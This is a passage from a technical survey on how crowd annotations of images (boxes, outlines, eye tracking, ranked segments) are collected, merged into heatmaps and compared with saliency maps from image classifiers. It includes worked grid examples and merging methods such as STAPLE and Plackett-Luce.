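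In the first version, people didn't know when they had seen enough. Someone might find two players, answer "two" and miss a third in a part of the picture that was still blurred. Giving people the answer solved this. Also showing them the unblurred original made the maps worse, probably because people found it hard to imagine what another person would need when they could see everything themselves.

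Box and outline tasks resemble this last version, since the annotator sees the full photograph and already knows the label. The results from Das and colleagues suggest that people in this position are poor judges of what is informative. The comparison isn't exact, because participants in that study answered questions instead of explaining labels.

Das and colleagues used the second version for the full collection. About 800 workers produced maps for almost 60,000 question-image pairs. For a smaller set, three people worked on each pair, and the average rank correlation between their maps was 0.62. Rank correlation compares how two maps order the pixels by importance, and is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated ones. The best question-answering network of the time reached 0.26 against the human maps. A single map, brightest in the middle and used for every picture, reached 0.46. People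 put the interesting thing near the centre when they take photographs, so a map can partly agree with human marks without using anything in the picture.

Annotators also need to know how much to mark. Das and colleagues distinguish regions that are sufficient for an answer from regions that are necessary. If a dog's head is sufficient to recognise the breed, so is the whole dog, and so is the whole photograph, which means an instruction to mark "enough" sets no upper limit. Asking for what is necessary has the opposite problem, because hardly any single pixel is necessary. Someone can black out scattered pixels almost anywhere without preventing recognition. In *Efficiently Crowdsourcing Visual Importance with Punch-Hole Annotation*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) use larger pieces. They divide a chart into a grid and remove some of the squares to find out which ones people need to answer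 a question about the chart. Their results are preliminary and cover only basic charts.

A game can also limit how much people mark. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) used a game called Clicktionary, in which a "teacher" uncovered small squares of an image for a "student" who started with a blank screen and had to name the object. Pairs of players were hard to find, so *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) replaced the student with a neural network. In this version, ClickMe, players painted over the most informative parts of an image, and the network tried to recognise the object from those parts alone. Each round lasted at most seven seconds, players scored more points the sooner the network succeeded, and the best players won prizes. The game drew 1,235 players, who made 472,946 maps for 196,499 ImageNet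 images.

The collection is very large, but it has fewer than three maps per picture, so it shows little about how people differ on any one picture. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) reports that the maps mostly cover the object, especially its front or face, although players were free to paint the background. Because their partner was a network, players could in theory have learned to mark what helps a network instead of what helps a person. Linsley and colleagues checked this by including the Clicktionary pictures, and the maps from the two games were strongly correlated.

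### Ranked segments and eye movements

People can also choose from ready-made segments. *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used software to divide each of 300 ImageNet pictures into 50 segments of similar colour. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led *Saliency-Bench*.) Workers saw the picture with its label and clicked on the segments that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important. Each worker produced an ordered list, which contains more information than a box. The segments also follow the edges of objects, so workers don't need a steady hand, but they can't mark only part of a segment.

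Zhang and colleagues had five workers rank the segments of each image, paying them $7.50 an hour. They admitted only the platform's most reliable workers and mixed in test questions with known answers. The instructions encouraged workers to include background segments if these helped. The workers' rankings agreed fairly well, scoring 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the most weight to the top of each list.

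Eye tracking uses a camera to record where a person looks and for how long, instead of asking for their opinion. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, warn that this isn't a direct record of which parts of an image people use either. People can recognise the general type of a scene at a glance, without moving their eyes. When their eyes do move, they look at faces, at the centre of the screen and at places where they expected to find something but didn't.

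Eye tracking also requires a laboratory and can test only one person at a time. Tracking mouse movements over a blurred image is a cheaper substitute. *A Deep Learning Framework for Visual Attention Prediction and Analysis* (2025) reports an earlier result in which mouse tracking scored 0.86 and eye tracking 0.89 on a standard measure of how well a map predicts where people look. But mouse data that closely match gaze also reproduce its biases.

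| Format | What one person yields | Time or pay | Can people mark background? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight object box | One rectangle | 25.5 seconds to draw, about 7 with extreme clicking | Only by accident, in the corners of the box |
| Free outline (Mohseni and colleagues) | One or more irregular regions | About 12 seconds and 4 cents | No, a mask removes it |
| Ranked segments (Zhang and colleagues) | An ordered list, on average 17 or 18 of the 50 segments | $7.50 an hour | Yes, the instructions encouraged it |
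| Sharpening a blurred image (Das and colleagues) | A graded map | About 20,000 paid tasks for the whole collection | Yes, and some questions require it |
| Painting for a network (Linsley and colleagues) | A trail of small squares | At most 7 seconds, unpaid apart from prizes | Yes, but players rarely did |
| Eye tracking (Müller and colleagues) | Points of gaze, each with a duration | €8 an hour or course credit, in a laboratory | Yes, often unintentionally |

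A single box or outline marks everything inside it as equally important. The gradation in an annotation heatmap then comes entirely from differences between annotators, so these formats need more annotators than sharpening or ranking does. A box also can't follow an object's shape, so even a perfectly drawn box around a dog lying diagonally across the picture includes a lot of background.

### Whether people mark what they use

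All the formats except eye tracking rely on people knowing what helps them recognise an object. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a second task. They merged the five workers' lists for each image into one order, then revealed the segments in that order to new people, one at a time. After each segment, a person could make up to three guesses, and after 25 segments the whole image appeared. Those who needed the fewest segments for an image earned a three-cent bonus.

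Other people saw the same images in an order that came from a neural network. Zhang and colleagues used SHAP to rank the segments for each of three networks, all of which had classified all 300 images correctly. Five people guessed each image in each of the four orders. In total, 309 people took part, none of whom had worked on the first task.

| Source of the order | Images recognised within five segments | Images recognised overall | Average number of segments, easy images | Average number of segments, difficult images |
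|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 217 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 62 | 222 | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| Inception-V3 | 21 | 236 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| VGG19 | 16 | 244 | 13.1 | 15.8 |

People recognised almost twice as many images within five segments when the segments followed Inception-ResNet-V2's order as when they followed the order other people had chosen. In the images with the largest differences, Zhang and colleagues found that the human order began with the object itself, while the network's order also put some of the surroundings near the top. For a kimono, people had picked pieces of the garment, which look like any patterned cloth on their own. The network's first segments included the faces and hands of the women wearing it. For a picture of a coil, people guessed correctly after a median of two segments in the network's order and more than 20 in every other order.

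The human order sometimes needed fewer segments than the networks' orders. For a boathouse, for example, people had mostly chosen the building, while the networks' first segments showed sky, river and grass. Compared with Inception-ResNet-V2's order, the human order needed fewer segments on 73 of the easy images and more on 104. On the difficult images, it needed fewer on 25 and more on 26.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people aren't always good at choosing the most informative segments, and suggest that people may use more context than they are aware of. If so, annotation heatmaps would miss some of what people use. For example, if the women's faces help people recognise a kimono but nobody marks them, an explanation map that includes the faces gets a worse score even though people use them too.

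The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It shows which segments help a person who is guessing from fragments. The workers who ranked the segments could see the whole photograph, and someone who can see the entire kimono may not need the faces. The workers also did not know that anyone would have to guess from their choices. Zhang and colleagues deliberately withheld this and say that a different framing might change the result. The tasks from Das and colleagues and from Linsley and colleagues have such a framing, since their participants were marking for somebody else.

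The background that people left out also can't explain the whole difference, because on the easy images people had selected 87% of the first five segments from Inception-ResNet-V2 too. The network's advantage must therefore come partly from the order of the segments. People may be better at choosing which parts belong in the explanation than at ranking them. Zhang and colleagues mention this as noise in the ranking after the first few segments.

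The overall totals are weaker evidence than the results for the first five segments, because when a ranking ran out of scored segments, the rest appeared in random order. VGG19 scored nearly every segment, so its ranking rarely ran out, and Zhang and colleagues think this may be one reason it came first overall. Only one of the three networks produced an order that beat the human order within the first five segments. With the other two networks' orders, people recognised 21 and 16 images by that point, compared with 33 for the human order.

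Linsley and colleagues got a more favourable result for human marks. They briefly showed 120 people pictures and gave them about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. Half saw only the parts that ClickMe players had painted as important. The others saw the parts that had drawn people's attention when they viewed the pictures without a task. Accuracy reached its maximum with 6% of the pixels visible in the ClickMe group, but only with the whole picture visible in the other group.

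The two studies are compatible because Linsley and colleagues show that a small marked area can be sufficient, while Zhang and colleagues show that another choice can be better. Deciding between "animal" and "no animal" is also much easier than coming up with the word "kimono". In addition, Linsley and colleagues compared the marks with free viewing, not with a network's choices.

A dog breed may be harder to mark than either. Zhang and colleagues excluded narrow classes such as "Persian cat" because ordinary workers can't be expected to know what distinguishes them. Most people can recognise a chihuahua, but to mark what separates it from the other small dogs in ImageNet, they would have to know which other dogs are among its 1,000 classes.

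### The same people, looking and drawing

Müller and colleagues had the same people mark the same pictures in three ways. The 60 pictures were 20 scenes with a single defining object (a lighthouse or a windmill), 20 rooms (an office or a dining room) and 20 landscapes (a desert or a wheat field). In the first round, 25 participants pressed a key to name the category while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. In the second, they also had to look deliberately at the areas most relevant to their decision. In the third, they drew an outline around the relevant area with the mouse.

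For comparison, Müller and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps from ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50. They reduced each map, human or Grad-CAM, to the 5% of the image with the highest values and measured the overlap with the Dice score:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two regions. Because each covers 5% of the image, the score is the share of one region that lies inside the other. Two regions placed at random would score about 0.05. Müller and colleagues also computed the ordinary correlation between the full maps.

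| | Single objects | Rooms | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dice score with Grad-CAM** | | | |
| Spontaneous gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Deliberate gaze | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| **Correlation with Grad-CAM** | | | |
| Spontaneous gaze | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Deliberate gaze | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Drawing | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| **Share of the image that at least one person marked or looked at** | | | |
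| Spontaneous gaze | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Deliberate gaze | 9% | 21% | 26% |
| Drawing | 14% | 74% | 61% |

On single objects, drawings overlapped with Grad-CAM clearly more than either kind of gaze did. Müller and colleagues had expected no difference there. One reason they give is that people looked at boats near a lighthouse but left them out when they drew. On landscapes, the overlap between drawings and Grad-CAM was no better than chance.

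The last three rows help to explain why. When people were asked to outline what makes a desert a desert, some drew around all the sand and others around an arbitrary patch of it, both of which are reasonable. In offices, some outlined a computer screen, some the desk and some nearly the whole room. Once many people have marked most of the picture, the counts are nearly uniform, so which 5% ranks highest is close to arbitrary. The correlation avoids this problem because it uses the whole map, and it is just as high for landscapes as for single objects. So agreement depends on the type of image by only one of the two measures.

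The study also measured how closely people's drawings matched their own gaze. The Dice score between drawing and spontaneous gaze was 0.57 for single objects, 0.36 for rooms and 0.17 for landscapes. The two gaze tasks agreed better with each other, at 0.66, 0.54 and 0.44. Choosing drawing over gaze therefore makes a moderate difference for photographs with one clear subject and a large difference for landscapes, where the two methods mark mostly different regions.

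Drawing is not necessarily the better method because its results were closer to Grad-CAM. Müller and colleagues point out that this reasoning would be circular if the purpose is to find out how similar people and networks are. The order of the tasks may also have affected the results, since everyone drew last, after seeing each picture twice and after a round of deliberately looking at the relevant areas. People and Grad-CAM can also select different parts of the same object. On lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM tended to highlight the lower part of the building, while people preferred the upper part, which is more distinctive.

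### Boxes drawn with the help of models

Since 2025, models that process both images and text have taken over some of this work. For their new ImageNet boxes, Volkov and colleagues used a detection model to generate up to five boxes per image, which annotators could accept, change or delete. In the ongoing second round, the suggestions come from stronger models. An earlier case study from the same group looked at difficult images where GPT-4o's answers differed from those of trained annotators. The annotators adopted the model's answer, at least in part, in about half of the cases. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models do better together than either does alone, but they acknowledge that the suggestions may influence annotators' decisions.

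These boxes still record object extent, which a person can check against the picture when a box is suggested. That check works less well for diagnostic regions. *OpenVAM* (2026) comes closer to marking diagnostic regions by collecting eye-catching regions and written reasons. A language model helped produce both, and people verified them. Human raters gave these annotations an average score of 8.20. But a person who approves a suggested region might have drawn a different one, so approval is a weaker test than independent marking. If fifty people each approved the same suggestion, the resulting heatmap would also have no gradation.

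Models can also replace people at a later step, by grading the finished explanation maps. In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), two models scored Grad-CAM maps for 200 images. Their scores correlated with human annotators' scores at 0.54 and 0.50, while the annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.71 on average. The annotators were the paper's own authors, who may agree more than strangers would, and both models are now old.

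A stronger model might well predict where a crowd would draw its boxes. Researchers could test this by collecting boxes from the model and from a crowd on the same images with the same instruction. Until they do, a score against the model's boxes measures whether two models agree. Volkov and colleagues warn that when models supply a benchmark's reference answers, a good result may only reflect similar training data.

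The boxes can also be used to train a model. *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses boxes around the regions essential for answering a question about an image. The model gets a reward equal to the share of its saliency map that falls inside the boxes. After such training, a high overlap with boxes of the same kind is no longer independent evidence that the map is good, because the model was trained to produce that overlap.

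## How many boxes become one weighted heatmap

An annotation heatmap starts as a count. If $N$ people each draw one box on an image, and $B_a$ is the box of annotator $a$, the count at pixel $x$ is

$$n(x) = \sum_{a=1}^{N} [x \in B_a]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the pixel lies inside the box and 0 if it doesn't. There are two common ways to rescale the counts to between 0 and 1: dividing them by the number of annotators or dividing them by the largest count in the image.

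### Dividing by the crowd or by the peak

Dividing each pixel's count by the number of annotators gives the share of annotators who included that pixel, so a value of 0.6 means 60% in every picture. However, the heatmap may peak below 1, while a rescaled explanation map always peaks at 1. Even an explanation map with the right shape would then differ from the heatmap.

Dividing by the largest count (max-normalisation) removes this mismatch because both maps then peak at 1. But it hides weak agreement. Suppose 50 people box one picture and all of them include the dog's face. In a second, cluttered picture, they box different things, and the best-covered pixel lies inside only 10 boxes. After max-normalisation, the two pictures' heatmaps both peak at 1, and the second doesn't show that 40 people left out its brightest pixel. Publishing the share of people who included the brightest pixel alongside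 each heatmap would solve this.

Costa and colleagues write only that they normalised the counts to between 0 and 1, which could mean either division. Each of their pictures had one annotated dog, so at least one pixel probably lay inside nearly every box, and the two divisions would then give almost the same result.

A third option is to subtract the smallest count before dividing. This changes the result only if every pixel lies inside at least one box, for example when one person boxes the whole picture.

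### A dog on a six-by-six grid

Take a picture of 36 cells in which a dog fills the lower four rows, 24 cells in all. Its head is the 2 by 2 block at the dog's upper left. Three of five annotators box the whole dog and two box only the head. Every box contains the head, so its count is 5. The rest of the dog has a count of 3 and the background 0. Dividing by 5 gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0.6&0.6&0.6&0.6\\ 1&1&0.6&0.6&0.6&0.6\\ 0.6&0.6&0.6&0.6&0.6&0.6\\ 0.6&0.6&0.6&0.6&0.6&0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

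If two people box the dog and three box the head, the 0.6 becomes 0.4 and everything else stays the same:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0.4&0.4&0.4&0.4\\ 1&1&0.4&0.4&0.4&0.4\\ 0.4&0.4&0.4&0.4&0.4&0.4\\ 0.4&0.4&0.4&0.4&0.4&0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest count equals the number of annotators here, so both divisions give the same numbers.

The head gets a 1 in both grids, although in the first one most people thought the whole dog mattered. If 49 of 50 people boxed the whole dog and one boxed just the head, the head would still get a 1 and the rest of the dog would get 0.98. The peak therefore marks the area everyone included, which isn't necessarily an area anyone singled out. Only the drop from the head to the rest of the dog depends on how many people boxed just the head.

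Counting also gives more influence to people who draw large boxes. Each person adds 1 to every cell in their box, so a dog box adds 24 to the total and a head box adds 4. One could instead give each person a total weight of 1 and spread it evenly over their box. In the first grid, the head would then get 3/24 + 2/4 = 0.625 and the rest of the dog 3/24 = 0.125, or 1 and 0.2 after max-normalisation. This method treats a small box as stronger evidence about each of its cells. Whether that is right depends on whether people who drew large boxes thought every part was equally important, which can't be determined from the boxes.

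### What rectangles add to the heatmap

The dog in the example is rectangular, but an oval object fills only 79% of its tightest box, and the rest is background in the corners. If an object is four times as long as it is wide and tilted by 45 degrees, about two thirds of its box is background. Adding annotators doesn't help, because careful people all draw nearly the same box. The corners then get almost full weight in the heatmap, and an explanation map that correctly leaves them dark loses points.

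The same problem comes up when researchers use boxes for training. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, trained classifiers on chest X-rays in which radiologists had boxed the abnormalities. They point out that a rectangle around a lesion also encloses normal tissue, so rewarding a map for filling the box would teach the network to spread its evidence over healthy regions. Their training therefore penalises only strong saliency outside the box and does not constrain how saliency is distributed inside it. A comparison with an annotation heatmap, by contrast, usually rewards a map for being bright all over the box.

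The corners of boxes also make it hard to interpret what people included. In one heatmap from Costa and colleagues, some boxes take in part of a person's body as well as the dog. Those annotators may have thought the person was relevant, they may have drawn loosely, or the person may just have been inside the rectangle needed to enclose the dog. Costa and colleagues plan to collect polygons in future work, which would rule out the last explanation.

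If everyone boxes the whole dog, the heatmap is 1 nearly everywhere on it and slopes down to 0 around the edges, where people placed their lines a few pixels apart. The slope reflects differences in how steadily and carefully people drew. The eye and the flank get the same weight, so the heatmap can't rank the parts of the dog by importance, however many people took part. An explanation map that concentrates on the face then matches the heatmap poorly, even if everybody would have called the face the most important part.

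Partial boxes cause a different artefact. Suppose one person boxes the front four columns of the grid's dog and another boxes the rear four, so that their boxes overlap in the two middle columns. After max-normalisation, those two columns get 1, and the head and tail ends get 0.5. Yet neither person singled out the middle, and it may be the least distinctive part of the animal.

If every pair of boxes on an image overlaps, at least one point lies inside all of them. Along a straight line from any other pixel to that point, the number of boxes covering each pixel never falls, because any box that contains both ends of the line contains everything in between. The heatmap therefore has a single peak, so it can't show that the ears and the tail both matter while the back between them doesn't. Two separate peaks can appear only if some people's boxes don't overlap, or if each person may draw several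 boxes.

### How precisely a crowd fixes a pixel

Another fifty people would have produced a slightly different heatmap. If a share $p$ of all potential annotators would include a pixel, and $N$ of them take part independently, the standard error of the observed share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{N}}$$

The standard error is largest for a pixel that half the annotators mark, at about 0.07 with 50 annotators, 0.16 with 10 and 0.22 with 5. The true share usually lies within two standard errors of the observed one, so a pixel that 25 of 50 annotators marked could have a true share between roughly 0.36 and 0.64. Halving the standard error takes four times as many annotators.

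In the grid example, the difference between the two heatmaps comes from one person, and with five annotators it could easily be due to chance. With 50 annotators, the difference between a 30 to 20 split and a 20 to 30 split would be two standard errors, which is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence.

Zero counts are uncertain too. A pixel that none of 10 people marked might still be marked by as many as a quarter of the population (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 50 people, the limit is about 6%. Mohseni and colleagues used ten annotators per image, so a dark area in one of their masks can still contain something a sizeable minority would have marked.

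Max-normalisation magnifies these errors when agreement is weak. In the cluttered picture, where the best-covered pixel has a share of only 0.2, the software multiplies all shares by 5. A pixel with a share of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.04, which becomes about 0.21 on the new scale.

The errors of neighbouring pixels also don't cancel out. One person's box covers thousands of pixels, so replacing that person raises or lowers all of them together. Fifty annotators give only 50 independent opinions about a picture, even if it has 50,176 pixels. Averaging over many images helps less if the same people marked all of them. In Mohseni and Ragan's study, each of the ten participants marked all 100 pictures, so anyone who tended to mark large areas would have affected every mask.

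Researchers can use bootstrapping to check how much their conclusions depend on which annotators they happened to recruit. They repeatedly draw 50 annotators at random from the original 50, with replacement, build a new heatmap and rank the explanation methods again. If the top-ranked method changes in many of the repetitions, the crowd was too small to identify the best method. Bootstrapping measures only the variation from sampling annotators, so it can't detect mistakes that most of them share.

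### Measuring agreement

Before merging boxes, it makes sense to check how similar they are. The most direct measure is the average pairwise IoU, which is the area two annotators' boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over all pairs of annotators (1,225 pairs for fifty annotators).

In the grid example, two identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and a head box and a dog box have an IoU of 4/24, or 0.17. With three dog boxes and two head boxes, four of the ten pairs are identical and six are mixed, so the average IoU is 0.5. Two dog boxes and three head boxes give the same average but a different heatmap. Boxes scattered loosely around one spot could also average 0.5, but for a different reason. It therefore helps to look at the IoU of each pair, because two clusters of values, one near 1 and one near 0.17, indicate two groups of people with different ideas of the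 task.

Box size also affects agreement. Two boxes that each cover 80% of a picture have an IoU of at least 0.6 wherever they lie, so high agreement on a close-up portrait is weak evidence about people's judgement.

When a picture contains several objects and each person draws several boxes, someone must first decide which boxes belong together. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), which proposes a method for measuring agreement in such tasks, gives an example in which two annotators each drew two boxes and all four covered almost the same area. Matching by overlap alone was ambiguous, but pairing each box with the other annotator's box of the same class resolved the ambiguity. Using the class labels changed the numbers modestly but consistently.

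The most relevant comparison for evaluating explanation maps is between two halves of the crowd. It involves randomly splitting the 50 annotators into two groups of 25, building a heatmap from each group, and measuring the difference between the heatmaps with the same formula used for the explanation maps. Repeating this with many random splits gives a stable average. If two explanation methods differ by much less than that average, the difference between them deserves little attention.

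The halves are noisier than the full heatmap, so this benchmark is somewhat too lenient. If the two halves have a correlation of $r$, a standard correction estimates the correlation between two full crowds as $2r/(1+r)$. For example, 0.8 becomes 0.89. Costa and colleagues report no agreement figure for their 50 annotators, so readers can't compare the small distances between some of their methods with the variation among annotators.

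Low agreement between annotators isn't always a failure. *Predicting Foreground Object Ambiguity and Efficiently Crowdsourcing the Segmentation(s)* (2017) observes that some images have more than one valid main object. It had five workers vote on whether each image showed a single, unambiguous one, at two cents per vote, which is cheaper than having several people draw outlines and comparing them. The plan is then to collect the whole range of valid outlines for the ambiguous images. The paper also warns that high agreement can mislead, because workers may mark whatever is easiest to mark and could then agree for reasons unrelated to importance.

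### Other ways to merge the boxes

Counting boxes gives every annotator equal weight. Most alternatives were developed for tasks with a correct answer, such as outlining a tumour, and try to recover that answer from annotations that disagree. This is sensible for marking an object's extent. But when annotators mark diagnostic regions, 30 may consider a dog's head sufficient while 20 want the whole dog. These methods would then have to treat one group as mistaken or produce a compromise that nobody proposed.

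*Union and majority vote.* The union marks every pixel that at least one person included. Faruqui and Dubey merge radiologists' boxes for the same abnormality this way, counting overlaps once. This suits them because they only need to know where evidence is allowed to be. In a crowd of fifty, however, one careless person who boxes the whole image would ruin the result. Mohseni and colleagues call their merging step a "union operation", but their masks show how often people selected each area, so it is a count. Majority vote keeps the pixels that more than half of the annotators included. It is robust to careless annotators but unstable near a tie. In the grid example, one person's change of mind shrinks the region from 24 cells to 4.

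Clipping the counted boxes to the object's exact outline, as Mohseni and colleagues did with their freehand marks, would remove the corners. The plateau and the false peak in the middle of the dog would remain, since both lie on the object. Clipping also requires someone to outline every object exactly, as two of the researchers did for their benchmark.

*STAPLE.* Warfield, Zou and Wells (2004), in *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)*, wanted to combine outlines on medical images without knowing in advance which raters were good. Their algorithm estimates the true region and the quality of each rater together. A rater's quality consists of two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of the true region that the rater marked, and specificity is the share of the outside that the rater left unmarked. *Quantification of LV function and mass by cardiovascular magnetic resonance*,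 which used STAPLE to merge outlines of the heart, describes two alternating steps:

1. Given the current estimates of sensitivity and specificity, calculate for each pixel the probability that it belongs to the true region.
2. Given these probabilities, recalculate each rater's sensitivity and specificity.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Leaving aside the spatial constraints that Warfield and colleagues add, the odds that a pixel is inside are

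$$\frac{f}{1-f}\prod_{\text{marked it}}\frac{s_a}{1-t_a}\prod_{\text{left it out}}\frac{1-s_a}{t_a}$$

where $s_a$ and $t_a$ are rater $a$'s sensitivity and specificity and $f$ is the probability of being inside before anyone has marked anything.

In the first grid, suppose all five people start with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and $f$ is 0.5. Three people marked the dog's body and two left it out, so the odds for the body are $9^3/9^2 = 9$, a probability of 0.9. In the second step, the sensitivity of the two people who boxed the head drops to 0.18, because they missed most of a region that is probably real. Their votes against the body then count for less, and the body's probability rises further. The algorithm converges on the whole dog and gives the two head-boxers a sensitivity of 0.17. With two dog boxes and three head boxes, it converges on the head and gives the dog-boxers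 a specificity of 0.38. In both cases, it treats a reasonable opinion about what to box as inaccurate annotation.

More raters push the probabilities closer to 0 or 1. If 26 of 50 people mark a pixel and all have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the probability is 0.99, whereas the fraction of people who marked it is 0.52. Researchers often then apply a threshold, which removes any remaining gradation. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* used a threshold of 0.95, and *Automated hippocampal segmentation algorithms evaluated in stroke patients* used 0.999.

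STAPLE works on boxes too. *Analyzing inter-reader variability affecting deep ensemble learning for COVID-19 detection* used it to merge the boxes two radiologists drew on chest X-rays. With only two readers, however, there is no third opinion to show which one is the outlier.

*Weighted boxes fusion* merges the coordinates of the boxes instead of voting on pixels. Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva (2019) developed it to combine the boxes that several object detection networks draw around objects. It goes through the boxes from the most to the least confident. If a box's IoU with an existing merged box is above a threshold, typically 0.55, it joins that merged box's cluster, and the merged box moves to the average of its members' coordinates, weighted by confidence. Otherwise it starts a new cluster. At the end, each cluster's confidence is scaled by the share of detectors that contributed to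 it.

For a crowd, one could give every box the same confidence. The head box and the dog box have an IoU of 0.17, so the method keeps them separate and outputs a dog box with weight 0.6 and a head box with weight 0.4. This preserves the disagreement and shows the two groups more clearly than the heatmap does. However, the method blends opinions that are less distinct. A box around the front four columns has an IoU of 0.67 with a box around the whole dog, so the method would replace both with a five-column box that nobody drew. Equal confidences also make the order of the boxes arbitrary, and the clusters can depend on that order.

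Solovyev and colleagues suggest using the method to average the labels of several radiologists, which they expect would make the labels more accurate, but their experiments are on detectors. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects, merging two detectors' boxes this way scored 0.534 on the usual accuracy measure, compared with 0.527 for keeping only the most confident of the overlapping boxes. This is evidence about finding the extent of objects, and it doesn't apply to boxes that mark what an annotator considers important.

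Bayesian models of annotator skill assume that each edge a person draws is the true edge plus an error, and that some people make larger errors than others. They estimate each person's typical error from many images and return a range of plausible positions for the true box. Someone whose edges are usually off by 4 pixels gets nine times the weight of someone who is usually off by 12. These models work well when annotators disagree because they draw imprecisely, but badly when two groups are answering different questions, because the most plausible single box will often lie between the two groups' boxes. A version that allows several possible true boxes per image would avoid this problem but needs more annotators.

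The following table applies the methods to the two grids. For the skill model, it assumes that all five people are equally precise.

| Method | Three dog boxes, two head boxes | Two dog boxes, three head boxes | Assumes one true region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Head 1, rest of dog 0.6 | Head 1, rest of dog 0.4 | No |
| Union | Whole dog | Whole dog | No, but treats all marks alike |
| Majority vote | Whole dog | Head | In effect, yes |
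| STAPLE | Whole dog | Head | Yes |
| Weighted boxes fusion | Dog box 0.6, head box 0.4 | Dog box 0.4, head box 0.6 | One per cluster |
| Skill model with one true box | A box of 4.4 by 3.2 cells | A box of 3.6 by 2.8 cells | Yes |

### Merging ranked segments

Zhang and colleagues merged their workers' ordered lists of segments with the Plackett-Luce model, which gives each segment a strength and treats a ranking as a series of choices. They used it because averaging the positions doesn't work well when each worker chose different segments and a different number of them.

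*A simple discriminative training method for machine translation with large-scale features* (2019) explains the model as a horse race, the setting for which it was first proposed. Each horse's chance of coming first equals its strength, where the strengths add up to 1. The winner then leaves the field, and the remaining horses compete for second place in proportion to their strengths, and so on. For an order $\pi$ of items with strengths $p$, the probability is

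$$P(\pi) = \prod_j \frac{p_{\pi(j)}}{1 - \sum_{t<j} p_{\pi(t)}}$$

If a dog's head has a strength of 0.5, its chest 0.3 and its tail 0.2, the order head, chest, tail has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.3. The reverse order has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.075. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the workers' lists most probable. Zhang and colleagues then sorted the segments by strength.

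Plackett-Luce assumes one set of strengths for everybody, although it doesn't assume one true box. If half of the workers always put the head before the tail and the other half always do the reverse, the model gives both the same strength, as if every worker were undecided, even though each has a firm view. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) found that a more flexible model, based on the normal distribution, explained the variation in human rankings better, and argued that Plackett-Luce is inherently limited in capturing differences between people.

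Later extensions deal with this in different ways. *DATELINE* (Han, 2018) weights workers by their estimated quality, which reduces the influence of careless workers but could also silence a minority with a different view. The software described in *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) can divide people into subgroups by known characteristics, such as dog owners and everyone else, and fit separate strengths to each. *MoPLEx* (2026) finds the groups from the rankings themselves by jointly fitting several Plackett-Luce models and the share of rankings that belongs to each. It was developed for rankings of text responses, but it would also suit image segments. However, Zhang and colleagues had only five lists per image, which is too few to tell two groups of people from one group with varied tastes.

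## How the distance between an explanation and the human heatmap is measured

In the six-by-six example, three of five people boxed the whole dog and two boxed only its head. The annotation heatmap is therefore 1 on the 4 cells of the head, 0.6 on the other 20 cells of the dog and 0 on the 12 background cells. Suppose two saliency methods produce maps A and B for the same picture. Map A is 1 on the head and 0 elsewhere, and map B is 1 on the whole dog and 0 elsewhere. The distance formula can change which map is closer to the heatmap.

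### Overlap between two regions

The oldest measures compare regions, not graded maps. If $S$ is the set of pixels that an explanation highlights and $G$ is the set that people marked, the intersection over union is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S \cup G|}$$

Computing IoU requires turning the annotation heatmap into a region, for example by majority vote, which selects the whole dog here. Map B then has an IoU of 1 and map A has 0.17. If one person boxes the head instead of the whole dog, the two scores swap.

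An IoU of 0.17 doesn't tell a reader whether the map highlighted too little or too much. Boggust and colleagues therefore add two more measures in *Shared Interest*:

$$\text{ground truth coverage} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{saliency coverage} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}$$

Ground truth coverage is recall, and saliency coverage is precision. When people marked the dog, map A has a ground truth coverage of 0.17 and a saliency coverage of 1, because it covers only a small part of the dog and nothing outside it. When people marked the head, map B has the reverse. Either number is easy to maximise alone. Highlighting the whole picture gives a ground truth coverage of 1, and highlighting one pixel inside the box gives a saliency coverage of 1.

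The same error in pixels also lowers IoU more for small objects. Shifting a box 10 pixels sideways reduces its IoU with the original to 0.82 if the box is 100 by 100 pixels, and to 0.33 if it is 20 by 20.

Overlap with object regions is still a standard test. *ConEx* (2026) explains a classifier through concepts that people can recognise. It takes the five methods that did best in an earlier comparison and checks how well their maps align with human-annotated object regions on ImageNet.

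### The pointing game

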